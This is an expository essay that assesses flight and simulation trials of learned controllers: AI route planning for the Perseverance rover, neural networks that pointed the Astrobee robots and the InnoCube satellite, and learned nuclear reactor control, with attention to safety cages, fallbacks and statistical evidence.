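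Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. By the zero-failure formula, the failure rate could still be as high as 78 per cent after two successes, at 95 per cent confidence. The drives also tested the whole process, including the simulation, the drivers' corrections and the rover's obstacle avoidance, so they do not show how good the model's routes were by themselves. Neither account compares those routes with human routes over the same ground. Anthropic, which makes the model, reports that JPL's engineers estimate the method will halve planning time, but this is a forecast.

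### Why a planner can be less predictable

The model ran on Earth, hours or days before any movement, so a slow or odd answer would have done no harm. If a check rejects a plan, the planner can try again. Checking is usually much easier than planning, because it tests one plan against the constraints rather than searching billions of plans.

Suppose a fraction q of a generator's plans are bad, and the checker passes a fraction m of the bad plans and all the good ones. The share of accepted plans that are bad is then

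q·m / (1 − q + q·m)

With q = 0.2 and m = 0.01, this is about one in 400. A generator that is wrong one time in five becomes fairly safe, and each accepted plan takes an average of 1.25 attempts.

An inner loop that issues ten commands a second leaves a tenth of a second to check each one, which is enough for a simple filter but not for a detailed simulation or a human review. It issues 864,000 commands a day, so an error rate of one in a million still produces almost one bad command a day. A single bad command may matter little if the loop corrects it after the next measurement, whereas a bad plan can run for hours. The planner's advantage therefore depends on somebody using the available time to check the plan. The same applies to language models proposed for reactor control, where a suggested power schedule leaves time for a check but a direct command to the rods may not.

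A planner is also useless if it produces a plan too late. Remote Agent needed at least 50 minutes to replan, while a 20-minute delay would have ended LADEE's mission. Engineers therefore have to prepare alternative plans for such events in advance.

### Plans that pass the check and still fail

Simulated checks of a plan can miss the same kinds of errors as simulated tests of a controller. If a map marks loose sand as firm ground, the simulator predicts a safe drive, and a reviewer using the same map will probably agree. Loose sand can permanently strand a rover, as it did NASA's Spirit in 2009.

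Repeated attempts can make the problem worse. Suppose that of every 100 routes a poor generator produces, five are good, 94 have faults the simulator detects, and one crosses the hidden sand. The simulator passes six routes, and one of them is bad. If a better generator produces 90 good routes and one across the sand, one in 91 accepted routes is bad. A checker therefore cannot make up for an arbitrarily poor generator, because retrying until a plan passes also selects plans with faults the checker misses.

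New information can expose these mistakes. In the December drives, the most useful check described was probably the drivers' review of the ground-level pictures, because these contained details the model had not seen. Measurements during the drive can also help. If the wheels have turned enough to cover ten metres but the cameras show only four metres of progress, the rover can stop and wait for help, whatever the map shows.

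Even a correct plan needs working software to carry it out. Deep Space 1's engine kept running because the executive, the software carrying out the plan, deadlocked before it reached the command to stop the engine. Checking the plan more thoroughly would not have revealed the deadlock, but a separate timer on the engine could have ended the burn.

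## Neural networks that have pointed satellites

An attitude controller issues a command every second or faster, too fast for a person to review each one the way they can review a rover's route before it drives. Developers of a neural network controller therefore have to rely on testing before the flight and automatic limits during it. Several teams have attempted to control attitude with a neural network in space since 2022. The ones that succeeded chose machines that could stop safely, so a bad command was unlikely to cause lasting damage.

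### First attempts

Airbus engineers made an early attempt in 2022 on OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite for testing new software. Their method, HOPAS, uses reinforcement learning while the spacecraft is operating. Engineers usually tune a fixed controller cautiously so that it works in all realistic conditions, and ESA notes that this makes pointing less precise. Airbus wanted HOPAS to recover some of the lost precision by adding learned corrections to the fixed controller's commands. But ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* still lists a complete performance campaign in flight as a next step. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full system controlled a satellite only in simulation and ground tests. The later flights described here used networks trained on the ground.

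Two of these tests took place inside the International Space Station, on NASA's Astrobee robots. An Astrobee is a cube about 30 centimetres wide that floats through the cabin and steers with electric fans. On 13 February 2025, a network helped one robot plan its movements. The robot's planning software improves a trial path in steps, normally starting from a straight line, until it meets limits on speed, force and distance from obstacles. Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone (2025), in *Deep Learning Warm Starts for Trajectory Optimization on the International Space Station*, trained a network on about 13,000 finished paths to suggest a better starting point. Its suggestions cut the number of steps by 60 per cent for movements that included rotation, and by half among obstacles like those in the training data. A poor suggestion might waste computing time, but the conventional software still had to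 enforce the limits.

The US Naval Research Laboratory gave its network more authority. On 27 May 2025, the network replaced the Astrobee robot's usual controller and calculated the force and torque itself. The team had trained it on 10,000 simulated robots at once, varying their mass because they did not know whether the robot in orbit would be carrying extra equipment (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*). They began with a simple half-metre move and increased the variation over 22 levels. In simulation, the network came within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal in 92 per cent of runs, compared with only about 10 per cent for a network trained on a wide range of goals from the start.

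On the station, the robot made eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. During its first attempt to dock, its position error exceeded a preset limit, and the software switched to NASA's usual controller, which held the robot in place. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues could not determine the cause but suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its position (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, 2025). An operator started a second attempt, which succeeded.

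If each manoeuvre had the 92 per cent chance of success seen in simulation, the chance of at least one failure in eight was about 49 per cent (1 − 0.92⁸), so a failure was not surprising. With one failure in eight, the true failure rate could be as high as 47 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, if the manoeuvres were independent and equally difficult. The fallback worked when the manoeuvre failed.

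The network was also less accurate than NASA's controller. In NASA's simulator, that controller handled changes in mass about as well as the network did, without any training on them. Training under varied conditions had therefore made the network usable but had given it no advantage over NASA's controller.

### Training a controller for InnoCube

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin built to test new technology, including a wireless link between its components. It launched on 14 January 2025. A Würzburg team then used it for the LeLaR project, in which a neural network directly controlled the satellite's three reaction wheels.

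Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the attitude error, the rate of rotation and the wheel speeds for both the current second and the one before, and the network's last command. The two successive readings show how the satellite responded to that command. The network returns three torques, one for each wheel. It has three hidden layers of 64 units and roughly 11,000 weights, and fits in a file of about 105 kilobytes. InnoCube's 40-megahertz processor takes about 38 milliseconds to run it, less than 4 per cent of the one-second interval.

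The team trained the network entirely in simulation and gave the simulated satellite different properties from run to run. Its moment of inertia varied by up to 15 per cent about each axis, and its orbit varied slightly. To make the sensor errors realistic, the researchers put a test copy of the satellite in a vacuum chamber, cooled it, switched off the pumps and recorded its sensors as it warmed up. They then simulated each sensor as

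reading = true value + fixed error + random error

The fixed error stayed the same throughout a run, while the random error changed every second. The team made both 20 per cent larger than estimated from the recordings. All this variation is meant to stop the network from relying on the exact properties of one simulated satellite, which the real satellite will not quite match.

The original design had a second network to control magnetic coils, which were supposed to keep the wheels turning faster than about 350 revolutions per minute (rpm) because the wheels' speed measurements are poor below that. The coils need more than 2,000 seconds to do this, but the early tests had to fit into a ground station pass of at most 12 minutes. The team therefore flew only the network that controls the wheels.

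After the launch, the team also tightened the satellite's safety limits, including a maximum rotation rate of 20 degrees a second. The first network had trained without such a limit and might have exceeded it on a long turn, triggering a shutdown. The researchers retrained it with penalties for rotating faster than 10 degrees a second and for changing its commands abruptly. They also started some runs with the satellite already rotating and allowed for larger magnetic disturbances. The retraining took a billion one-second steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

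### The first manoeuvre and the seven that followed

The original network flew first, on 30 October 2025. InnoCube had to turn about 149 degrees and was already rotating at more than 2 degrees per second about one axis. It settled after 114 seconds, meaning here that the error stayed below 1 degree about every axis for at least 15 seconds. It then held the target for the remaining four and a half minutes of the test. That day's limits let the wheels change speed by only 50 rpm per second, about a seventh of what the network could use in training, so this was a reasonable test of robustness.

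The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) calls this the first time an AI has controlled a satellite's attitude in orbit. The Astrobee test came five months earlier, but that robot flew inside a space station, so the two teams' claims to be first do not conflict.

On 17 December the retrained network performed seven manoeuvres in a row, at two-minute intervals. The first began from the satellite's existing attitude and needed a turn of only about 27 degrees. Before each later manoeuvre, the software changed its record of the current attitude to put the target 120 degrees away, so the satellite did not have to return to its starting position. The team later simulated all seven from the same starting conditions.

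| Manoeuvre | Angle to turn | Settling time in orbit | Settling time in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27° | 44 s | 14 s |
| 2 | 120° | 92 s | 38 s |
| 3 | 120° | 66 s | 38 s |
| 4 | 120° | 44 s | 36 s |
| 5 | 120° | 96 s | 38 s |
| 6 | 120° | 74 s | 38 s |
| 7 | 120° | 44 s | 36 s |

The six 120-degree turns took 69 seconds on average in orbit, compared with 37 in simulation. Times in orbit ranged from 44 to 96 seconds, while the simulated times differed by only two seconds. An operator who relied on the simulated times would have scheduled observations too early. Once the satellite settled, it pointed about as accurately as in the simulation. Two days earlier, the network had completed six turns of different sizes, in 52 to 124 seconds.

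InnoCube has no star tracker, and in these experiments the software calculated the attitude from the gyros alone. The accuracy figures and the 1-degree threshold therefore apply to the calculated error, which may differ from the true one. A gyro error of 0.02 degrees a second, about the typical fixed error for one axis in the training simulation, would make the network cancel a rotation that did not exist, as Hitomi's controller did. After 100 seconds, the satellite would be 2 degrees off target, but the telemetry would show no error.

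Djebko and colleagues chose this arrangement to test the controller separately from the attitude sensors. That is reasonable for an experiment, but it means the flights did not show that the network could keep a camera on a star.

### Wheels that did not respond

Much of the difference between orbit and simulation probably came from the reaction wheels. After the software switched them on, each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds, a delay that the simulation did not include. On 13 December, for example, the three wheels started one after another, and the satellite took 58 seconds to settle.

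The wheels also had problems at low speeds. On 8 December, one of them twice failed to respond to the network's commands for several seconds and then jumped in speed, and the manoeuvre took 132 seconds. In another test, a wheel's measured speed jumped by about 185 rpm although the satellite's motion did not change, so the measurement was wrong. These problems are a more likely cause of the slow turns on 17 December than the starting delays, because the wheels only needed to start once, before the first manoeuvre.

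The team chose not to add these faults to the simulation and retrain the network because it wanted to find out whether the network could cope with conditions it had never encountered. The network did cope, but this may have had little to do with learning. Any controller that measures the error every second will keep correcting it and will finish the turn once the wheels respond. The varied training helped with the magnetic disturbances. The team had expected to cancel these with two sets of coils but could use only one, and the resulting error fell within the 25 per cent range it had simulated.

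### Why the comparison with the existing controller is unfair

InnoCube's existing controller, which uses the proportional-derivative rule described earlier, attempted the same series of seven manoeuvres on 15 December. It came within 1 degree in only three of them, taking 66 to 74 seconds. In the series of different turns, it succeeded in two of six, while the network succeeded in all 13 manoeuvres across both series.

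This comparison does not show that neural networks are better at pointing satellites, because engineers had designed the existing controller for much easier tasks. The payload that set the pointing requirements needed its antennas to point within 90 degrees of the direction away from Earth in one mode, and a reflector to point within 17 degrees of a ground station in the other. The 1-degree threshold was the network's training target. Engineers had tuned the existing controller by hand before the launch and had not adjusted it since. The two controllers also flew at different times and with different initial rotations, and the wheels behaved unpredictably. Djebko and colleagues present the results as a reference rather than a contest, and note that the existing controller moved the satellite more smoothly.

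The published settings suggest a simple reason why the existing controller missed the target. When the satellite is at rest and the roll error θ is small, the controller commands a torque of

0.0008 × θ/2 newton-metres

with θ in radians. For an error of 1 degree, or 0.0175 radians, this gives about 0.000007 newton-metres. But the smallest torque a wheel can produce, according to the simulation used for retraining, is 0.000015. On these figures, the wheel would not respond until the error reached about 2.2 degrees. The flight data fit this explanation. In all seven manoeuvres, the largest average error was in roll, and the controller passed every time when the researchers relaxed the threshold to 1.8 degrees.

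If this is right, a stronger setting for one axis might have brought the existing controller within 1 degree. In a fair test, engineers would retune the conventional controller with the same target and the same knowledge of the wheels, then alternate the two controllers in one session. Without such a test, the flights show only that the network met its target.

### A safety cage for a satellite that can tumble

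InnoCube's designers followed the European handbook's advice and put a safety cage around the network. They first listed how a faulty controller could damage the satellite. The main danger was rapid rotation, which could strain the flexible antennas, disrupt communication and make the solar panels less effective. They then set these limits, which operators could adjust from the ground:

| Quantity | Limit during the December tests |
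|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 1,500 rpm on two axes, 700 rpm on the third |
| Change in wheel speed | 100 rpm per second |
| Rotation of the satellite | 20 degrees per second about each axis |
| Length of an experiment | 15 minutes |

The limit on wheel speed also restricts how fast the satellite can rotate. If a spinning wheel stops and passes all its momentum to a satellite at rest, the satellite turns at

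wheel inertia × wheel speed / satellite inertia

A wheel at 1,500 rpm, or 157 radians per second, would turn InnoCube at 0.0000568 × 157 / 0.0428 = 0.21 radians per second, or about 12 degrees per second. A wheel at 700 rpm would turn the satellite at about 24 degrees per second around its long axis, where it is easier to turn. The wheel limits alone therefore do not guarantee the 20-degree-per-second limit, so the cage also has to monitor the satellite's rotation.

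A separate software module compares the measurements with these limits. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the module switches off the network, and the wheels and coils receive no commands. After a set time, the module also turns off the wheels to save power. The satellite may then tumble until operators intervene, but the solar panels on all its long sides generate more power than it uses, even while it tumbles.

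InnoCube's fallback is unusually simple because it only has to stop issuing commands. Safe mode on Hitomi and Lunar Trailblazer had to turn something in the right direction, and sign errors made it harmful. InnoCube's fallback would not work for a satellite whose panels face one way, which might drain its batteries while tumbling, or for a lander, which would crash.

The cage never had to intervene during the experiments, which is a good sign for the network, but the flights therefore provide no evidence that the fallback works when a learned controller goes wrong. The cage also depends on imperfect sensors. A false jump of 185 rpm in the measured wheel speed, more than a quarter of the 700-rpm limit, could cause an unnecessary shutdown if the wheel were already running fast. A faulty gyro could hide a real rotation from both the controller and the cage.

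### How much seven successes prove

By the zero-failure formula, seven successes out of seven give an upper limit on the failure probability, at 95 per cent confidence, of

1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35

Adding the six turns from 15 December lowers the limit to about 21 per cent.

Both figures assume that the manoeuvres were independent, which is doubtful. All seven took place within 15 minutes, on one satellite, at similar temperatures and with the same sensor errors, and six of them were the same turn. If a condition that would make the network fail was absent at the start of the session, it was probably absent throughout. Failure here also means only that the satellite did not settle within 1 degree in the time allowed, which for this satellite would be a nuisance rather than a danger.

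Improving the evidence would take fairly little further testing. At seven manoeuvres per session, 43 sessions would provide the 299 successes needed to support a failure limit of 1 per cent. The team would have to vary the turns and spread the sessions over different temperatures and orbital conditions, without retraining the network in between. The team next plans to run longer experiments in which the network also controls the magnetic coils, but the changed network would need its own record of successes.

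### A network that chose where to point

In the third kind of test, Hobbs and colleagues flew a network on a 6U CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a large shoebox. The network chose target attitudes, while the conventional control system drove the wheels. The work grew out of research in the US Air Force's STARS programme. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* explains that the programme evaluated its own methods in simulation for a hypothetical mission.

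The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a required direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of basic simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with control hardware. The processor tests exposed the error in the attitude calculation and the overly frequent commands mentioned earlier, and the team corrected both on the ground.

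In orbit, the network kept the sensor far enough from the Sun throughout the test. But from about 1,250 seconds, it no longer met the pointing requirement, because it turned the sensor away as the Sun approached the required direction.

This may have been the best available choice. The satellite can meet both requirements only when the Sun is at least 15 degrees from the required direction. If the Sun is 10 degrees away, for example, a sensor within 30 degrees of the required direction is at most 40 degrees from the Sun, which is too close. Hobbs and colleagues describe the turn as correct, but they do not state how close the Sun came to the required direction, so it is unclear whether the network had to give up the pointing goal or did so too early.

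The watchdog's predicted chance of meeting both requirements began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the network missed the pointing requirement. Its separate measure of unfamiliarity stayed low because similar situations had occurred in the simulations. The result is encouraging, but the problem was easy to foresee. In a 90-minute low orbit, the Sun's direction relative to the satellite's orbital frame can change by about 23 degrees in six minutes, and its path is known in advance. A short geometric calculation could therefore have predicted the conflict before the test began. A watchdog would be more useful for failures that no such calculation can predict, but the flight included none.

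The ground tests matched the flight more closely than InnoCube's simulations did. Attitude usually differed by less than 5 degrees, and the largest differences came while the satellite was settling after big turns. The match may have been closer partly because a conventional controller handled the wheels, so the network did not have to compensate for their behaviour directly. These comparisons used the satellite's actual starting state, which was known only after the flight, so the close match is evidence that the simulator was accurate, but not that the team could have predicted the flight.

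The campaign is hard to judge as a safety test for two reasons. The team did not inject faults into the hardware tests, so the tests do not show how the network would respond to a failed wheel or sensor. The team also left the results for the runtime guard to a later publication, so outsiders cannot tell whether a guard ever changed the network's commands during the flight. This matters because a network can come to depend on its guard, as Hamilton and colleagues found in their docking simulations.

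## Learned control of nuclear reactors

A reactor's response to its controls varies more than a satellite's. The effect of moving a control rod depends on the core's temperature, its power over the past day or two and the age of its fuel. A satellite's mass and shape hardly change between manoeuvres, so what a network learned from one set of equations still applies. Researchers have tested learned reactor controllers almost entirely in simulation, with a few trials on small research reactors.

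### Delayed neutrons

Each fission releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. If each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the last, the reactivity is

ρ = (k − 1) / k

Power is steady when ρ is zero and grows when ρ is positive. Suppose ρ is 0.001 and a new generation follows every 0.00002 seconds, a time written as Λ. If all neutrons appeared at once, power would grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, every

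T = Λ / ρ = 0.00002 / 0.001 = 0.02 seconds

Engineers call T the reactor period. No mechanical control rod could keep up with a period this short.

Reactors are controllable because about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons arrive late. They come from radioactive fragments of earlier fissions, after an average of about 12 seconds. A simple model has two equations, in which P is the power, C measures the stock of these fragments, β = 0.0065 is the delayed fraction and λ = 0.08 per second is the rate at which the fragments decay:

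dP/dt = ((ρ − β) / Λ) · P + λC

dC/dt = (β / Λ) · P − λC

As long as ρ is smaller than β, the prompt neutrons cannot sustain the chain reaction by themselves. Within a few hundredths of a second, power settles at the level that the delayed neutrons support, which is P = λΛC / (β − ρ). Putting this into the second equation gives a period of

T = (β − ρ) / (λρ) = 0.0055 / (0.08 × 0.001) ≈ 69 seconds

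The table shows the same model's results for larger reactivities. The jump is the rise in power during the first fraction of a second, before the slower growth begins.

| Reactivity | Initial jump in power | Period afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 18% | 69 s |
| 0.003 | 86% | 15 s |
| 0.005 | 333% | 3.8 s |
| 0.0075 | No pause in growth | 0.02 s |

In the last row, ρ is larger than β, so the prompt neutrons alone sustain the growth. These figures leave out the effect of temperature, and a full calculation uses six groups of fragments with different delays.

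Any controller, learned or not, must therefore be unable to add much reactivity quickly. At a reactor period of 0.02 seconds, power grows about 150-fold in a tenth of a second, while control rods take a second or two to fall into the core. A software limit might fail along with the controller, so designers also use hardware to limit how much reactivity each rod can add and how fast its motor can move it. If the motor can add at most 0.00005 of reactivity per second, a network that wrongly commands full withdrawal would take 100 seconds to add 0.005, which gives the protection system time to act. Within such limits, a controller does not have to be fast, because at a period of 69 seconds, power grows by only 1.5 per cent between commands sent once a second.

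### Temperature, xenon and ageing fuel

Most reactors partly regulate themselves. As the fuel warms, it captures more neutrons without fission, which lowers the reactivity. Suppose each degree lowers it by 0.00003. If a controller withdraws a rod and adds 0.001 of reactivity, power rises until the core is about 33 degrees hotter. This feedback also works in reverse, so cold water entering the core can raise the power even if no rod moves.

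Xenon causes a slower problem. Fission produces iodine, which decays into xenon with a half-life of about 6.6 hours. Xenon absorbs neutrons strongly and disappears in two ways, by decaying, with a half-life of about 9.1 hours, and by absorbing neutrons. In simplified form,

dI/dt = γ_I · P − λ_I · I

dX/dt = γ_X · P + λ_I · I − λ_X · X − σ · P · X

where I and X are the amounts of iodine and xenon, and the other symbols are constants. Suppose that at full power neutrons destroy four-fifths of the xenon and the rest decays. If the operators halve the power, the neutrons destroy xenon half as fast, but the iodine already in the core keeps producing it at nearly the old rate. With these half-lives, the amount of xenon rises by about 30 per cent over five or six hours. It then falls, passes its original level after about 20 hours and ends up about 17 per cent lower. To hold the power steady,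 the controller must first add reactivity for hours and later take it away again.

The fuel also changes over months. Plutonium builds up in it and produces fewer delayed neutrons than uranium. If β fell from 0.0065 to 0.005, a reactivity of 0.001 would give a period of 50 seconds instead of 69. Operators of pressurised water reactors also reduce the boron in the water as the fuel ages, which changes how strongly the reactor responds to the water's temperature. After a year, a frozen network trained only on fresh fuel would therefore be controlling a reactor that responds differently from the one it was trained on. Engineers can train the network on fuel of every age and give it the fuel's age as an input, or retrain it during the fuel's life and repeat the tests.

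### Reinforcement learning above conventional loops

A learned controller has a simpler task if conventional control loops handle the fast physics. Lim, Pylorof and colleagues (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors*, applied reinforcement learning this way to a 280-megawatt reactor with solid fuel pebbles and molten-salt cooling. Three conventional controllers adjusted the control rods and two pumps to regulate the power and the core's inlet and outlet temperatures. The rods could move at no more than 0.3 millimetres a second, which limited power changes to 5 per cent of full power a minute.

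The learned part was a supervisor that, once a month, set hourly power targets for the month ahead and decided whether to stop the plant for pump maintenance. Its reward balanced meeting the grid's requests against wear on the pumps. A separate filter, called a reference governor, predicted the effect of each target and lowered any target that would make the plant break one of three limits, two on salt flow and one on temperature.

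This reactor does not exist, so Lim and colleagues used a detailed simulator from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Because the simulator was too slow for training, they built a faster approximation, called a surrogate model, and then trained a neural network to approximate the surrogate. The supervisor learned from this network, which could simulate 60 months of operation in about a second.

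In a simulated year that began with partly worn pumps, the supervisor stopped the plant after a month to service them. The surrogate's error in core power stayed below 1 per cent over the first day, but the governor did not always keep the plant within its limits. In one example, the governor lowered the power because the surrogate predicted that the salt leaving a heat exchanger would exceed its limit of 617 °C. The salt still exceeded the limit in the detailed simulation because the surrogate slightly underestimated the temperature during the power change. The researchers had chosen the limits to demonstrate the method, so this breach would not have damaged a reactor, but a governor with the same error could let a plant exceed a safety limit.

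In another test, a fault in the steam generator sent warmer salt back towards the reactor. The original surrogate could not detect this because it received only the core power, which the conventional controllers kept on target. Lim and colleagues added a flow measurement and retrained the surrogate on examples of similar temperature changes. The simulated plant still broke the temperature limit when the fault began and several times afterwards. They suggest setting the governor's limits slightly lower to allow for errors in the surrogate, and write that the current surrogate is not accurate enough for operation close to the limits.

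The study compares the plant with and without the updating model during the fault, but it does not compare the learned schedule with one from a conventional planner. It therefore shows that the arrangement can work in simulation, but not that reinforcement learning improves it. The arrangement is sensible for a learned controller because the conventional loops still control the rods even if the monthly schedule is poor.

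### A language model that moves the rods once

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) gave a learned model more direct authority. They trained a small language model, with 360 million weights, to read a target power and write a position, a time and a speed for each of two groups of control rods, called banks. KOMODO, an open-source simulator of a pressurised water reactor, generated the training examples and carried out the trained model's commands.

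In the first stage of training, the model learned what valid rod commands look like, without seeing any power levels. In the second, it learned which commands produce which changes in power. A version that skipped the first stage almost never succeeded. The table shows, for each amount of training data, how often the final power came close to the target in 2,000 simulated runs.

| Training examples | Within 5% of target | Within 1% of target |
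|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.9% | 6.0% |
| 10,000 | 83.9% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 97.4% | 92.0% |

The model trained on the most data ended every run within 10 per cent of the target. Nearly all its misses of more than 5 per cent came when it moved both banks at once, which succeeded in only 23 of 75 attempts. Lee and colleagues also report a worst error of under 2 per cent, which cannot be right if 53 of the 2,000 runs missed by more than 5 per cent.

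The comparison controllers were weak. A rule that moved the rods in proportion to the requested change succeeded in 40.7 per cent of runs, and a version with six different settings succeeded in 75.8 per cent. Neither could correct its command during a run, because KOMODO accepts one command at the start and returns only the final power. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these rules do not represent good conventional control.

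If a controller gets no feedback while the power changes, a small error in the simulator becomes an error in the final power. For example, if the real rods were 10 per cent more effective than the simulated ones, a command meant to cut the power by 50 percentage points would cut it by about 55. A conventional feedback controller would stop the rods earlier.

The task was also narrow, because every run began at the same power with the rods in the same positions, and only the target changed. An engineer could solve the problem in advance for about 1,000 targets, spaced 0.1 per cent apart, and store the answers in a table. The table would probably perform as well as the language model, and a reviewer could check every entry.

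The score depends only on the final power, which leaves out much of what matters for safety. A run that overshot on the way would still pass. For changes of less than 10 per cent, the model succeeded in 86 per cent of runs, but if the targets were evenly spread, about half of those runs would end within 5 per cent of the target without any movement of the rods. At a failure rate of 2.65 per cent, a reactor that changed its power twice a day would miss its target about once every 19 days. Lee and colleagues present the model as one possible component alongside monitors and other defences, and they did not test it with faulty sensors or under abnormal conditions.

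### Copying an optimiser for 48 hours

A grid with much wind and solar power needs reactors to vary their output, which is called load following. Each change disturbs the xenon in the core for the next day or so, and the xenon can build up unevenly. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, trained neural networks for load following on a simulator of a pressurised water reactor. Two of the three work at Framatome, a French reactor designer.

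The networks decided how much boron or pure water to add to the coolant, while a conventional rule moved the rods. They had to keep the power balanced between the upper and lower halves of the core. The measure of balance is

axial offset = (power in upper half − power in lower half) / total power

If the upper half produces 52 per cent of the power and the lower half 48 per cent, the offset is 4 per cent. The offset had to stay within 5 percentage points of a reference value that depends on the operating conditions.

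An online optimiser can already do this by searching once a minute for the best injections over the next half-hour that respect the limit. The researchers recorded its decisions in 260 simulated runs of 48 hours, about 80,000 examples, and trained the networks to imitate them, a method called behaviour cloning. They then collected another 100 runs with the network in control, recording what the optimiser would have done in the states the network reached. This step matters because a small mistake by the network soon leads to conditions that the optimiser would have avoided.

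They compared four versions on 1,000 new runs. Two processed all the inputs together. The other two first processed three groups of inputs separately: slow quantities such as xenon and boron, fast ones such as power, and the expected demand. One of these also had an extra training term to make its internal signals overlap less.

| Network | Average difference from the optimiser's commands | Runs within the limit, network alone | Runs within the limit, network only starts the optimiser |
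|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs together, 64 units | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100.0% |
| Inputs together, 128 units | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Inputs separate | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| Inputs separate, less overlap | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100.0% |

The optimiser working by itself stayed within the limit in every run. The best network broke the limit in 2.2 per cent of runs, or about once in three months of continuous load following. Most of the breaches were small. In one example, power demand was rising, then suddenly fell after 15 hours, and the network let the offset drop too far.

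The network in the last row of the table copied the optimiser most accurately but broke the limit about twice as often as the network in the row above, so close imitation doesn't ensure safety. Accuracy is averaged equally over every minute, but staying within the limit depends on a few difficult minutes.

### The network as a starting point

The last column of the table comes from using the same networks differently, to give the optimiser a starting point. The optimiser normally starts each search from its previous solution, moved forward by a minute with the final command repeated, but this works badly when the demand has just changed. Here it started from the network's output instead, then improved that output and checked it against the limit. The network on the Astrobee robot was used in a similar way with the robot's planning software.

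This removes most of the danger from a bad output, because the optimiser can reject it. But the starting point still affects the result, since a search may settle in a poor local minimum, and the optimiser here also had to stop after 30 rounds. With the 128-unit network, four runs in 1,000 broke the limit, compared with none from the optimiser's usual starting point. Engineers could run the search from both points and choose the better valid answer, but they would still need a conventional fallback in case neither search finds one.

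Starting the optimiser from the network's output modestly reduced the computing time for a 48-hour run, from 348 seconds to about 290. Simulating the reactor took about 20 seconds of each run, so the unaided optimiser needed about 328 seconds for 2,880 decisions, or 0.11 seconds each. Because a decision is due only once a minute, the optimiser was already about 500 times faster than necessary on average on the server processor used in the tests, and there was little reason to replace it with a network. Beja-Battais and colleagues found larger savings after sudden changes in demand, which could matter on a slower plant computer or with a more detailed reactor model.

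Even with perfect scores, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent per run by the zero-failure formula, or about one breach in two years of continuous load following. The test runs came from the same random generator as the training runs, so their patterns of demand were new but of a familiar kind. Beja-Battais and colleagues say that the runs are not a strict test outside the training distribution. The results do not cover a failed pump, a stuck rod or a different reactor. Outsiders cannot fill these gaps, because the code, simulator and data are confidential.

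### Why simulators have to supply the data

Commercial reactors spend most of their time at steady power, well inside their limits. When a reading passes a limit, the protection system shuts the reactor down, so plants collect little data on how the reactor behaves under power beyond that limit. Plant archives therefore contain years of data from normal operation and very little else. The few severe accidents involved different designs and causes, and some instruments failed during them. Engineers can study parts of an accident on electrically heated test rigs, but they cannot put a power reactor through thousands of damaging accidents to train a neural network.

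Simulators supply the missing data, but engineers can check them best in normal operation, where records are plentiful. In an accident, water may boil in unexpected places and fuel may change shape, so the simulator's predictions are less certain, and the network has nothing else to learn from. The three studies mostly avoid this problem by covering only ordinary power changes and, in one case, a single type of fault, so their results are evidence about normal control rather than accidents.

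A simulator can also make a controller's task easier than it would be in a real plant. The networks that imitated the Framatome optimiser received the simulator's own values for iodine and xenon, which in a real plant must be calculated from the power history. An error in that calculation would also affect the optimiser, so the optimiser's check on the network would not remove it.

Lee and colleagues reported more than 94 per cent success on a second, simpler simulator, but only after repeating the training there. This shows that the training method can be reused, but not that a trained network can cope with an unfamiliar reactor. A stricter test would be to train the network on one simulator and run it, without retraining, on another written by different people.

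### Trials on real reactors

Automatic control that goes beyond fixed formulas has a long history on research reactors. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried fuzzy logic on the university's reactor in the 1980s, and a Belgian team did so on the BR1 reactor in the 1990s. A fuzzy controller uses written rules, such as "if power is slightly low, withdraw the rod slowly", and lets a measurement fit several rules to different degrees. If a reading counts as 60 per cent "slightly low" and 40 per cent "correct", and the rules call for 10 millimetres a minute and zero, the rod moves at

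0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 millimetres a minute

These trials used rules that people had written and a reviewer could read. They are poor evidence about trained networks, whose rules nobody has written down.

Lee and colleagues trace neural-network methods for reactor control back to at least the 1990s. They also write that the industry has used machine learning for diagnosis and document processing but has kept it out of reactor control. Lim and colleagues mention a diagnostic use on the AGN-201 research reactor, where a computer model looked for anomalies in real time. Such a system cannot move the control rods, although it can raise false alarms.

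Idaho National Laboratory (2026), a US government centre for reactor research, announced on 13 July that its staff and two universities had remotely and automatically adjusted the power of PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. They first used an ordinary digital control loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model. According to NucNet, the trial linked three sites in real time, including computers in Idaho and the reactor. The reactor's safety systems kept full control throughout.

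Published descriptions of the learned model differ. The laboratory writes that the model ran inside software that simulates the reactor's physics, while Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the model itself as doing the simulating. Neither description makes clear whether the model chose the rod movements directly or set targets for the conventional loop. The difference matters for safety because the conventional loop could limit the effect of a bad target.

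PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor, suits such experiments. It dates from 1962 and switched to digital control in 2019. The American Nuclear Society's *Purdue's research reactor aids in advanced reactor development* describes it as the only facility that the US regulator has licensed for a fully digital safety and control system. Purdue presents it as a test bed for digital communication, AI tools and cybersecurity methods.

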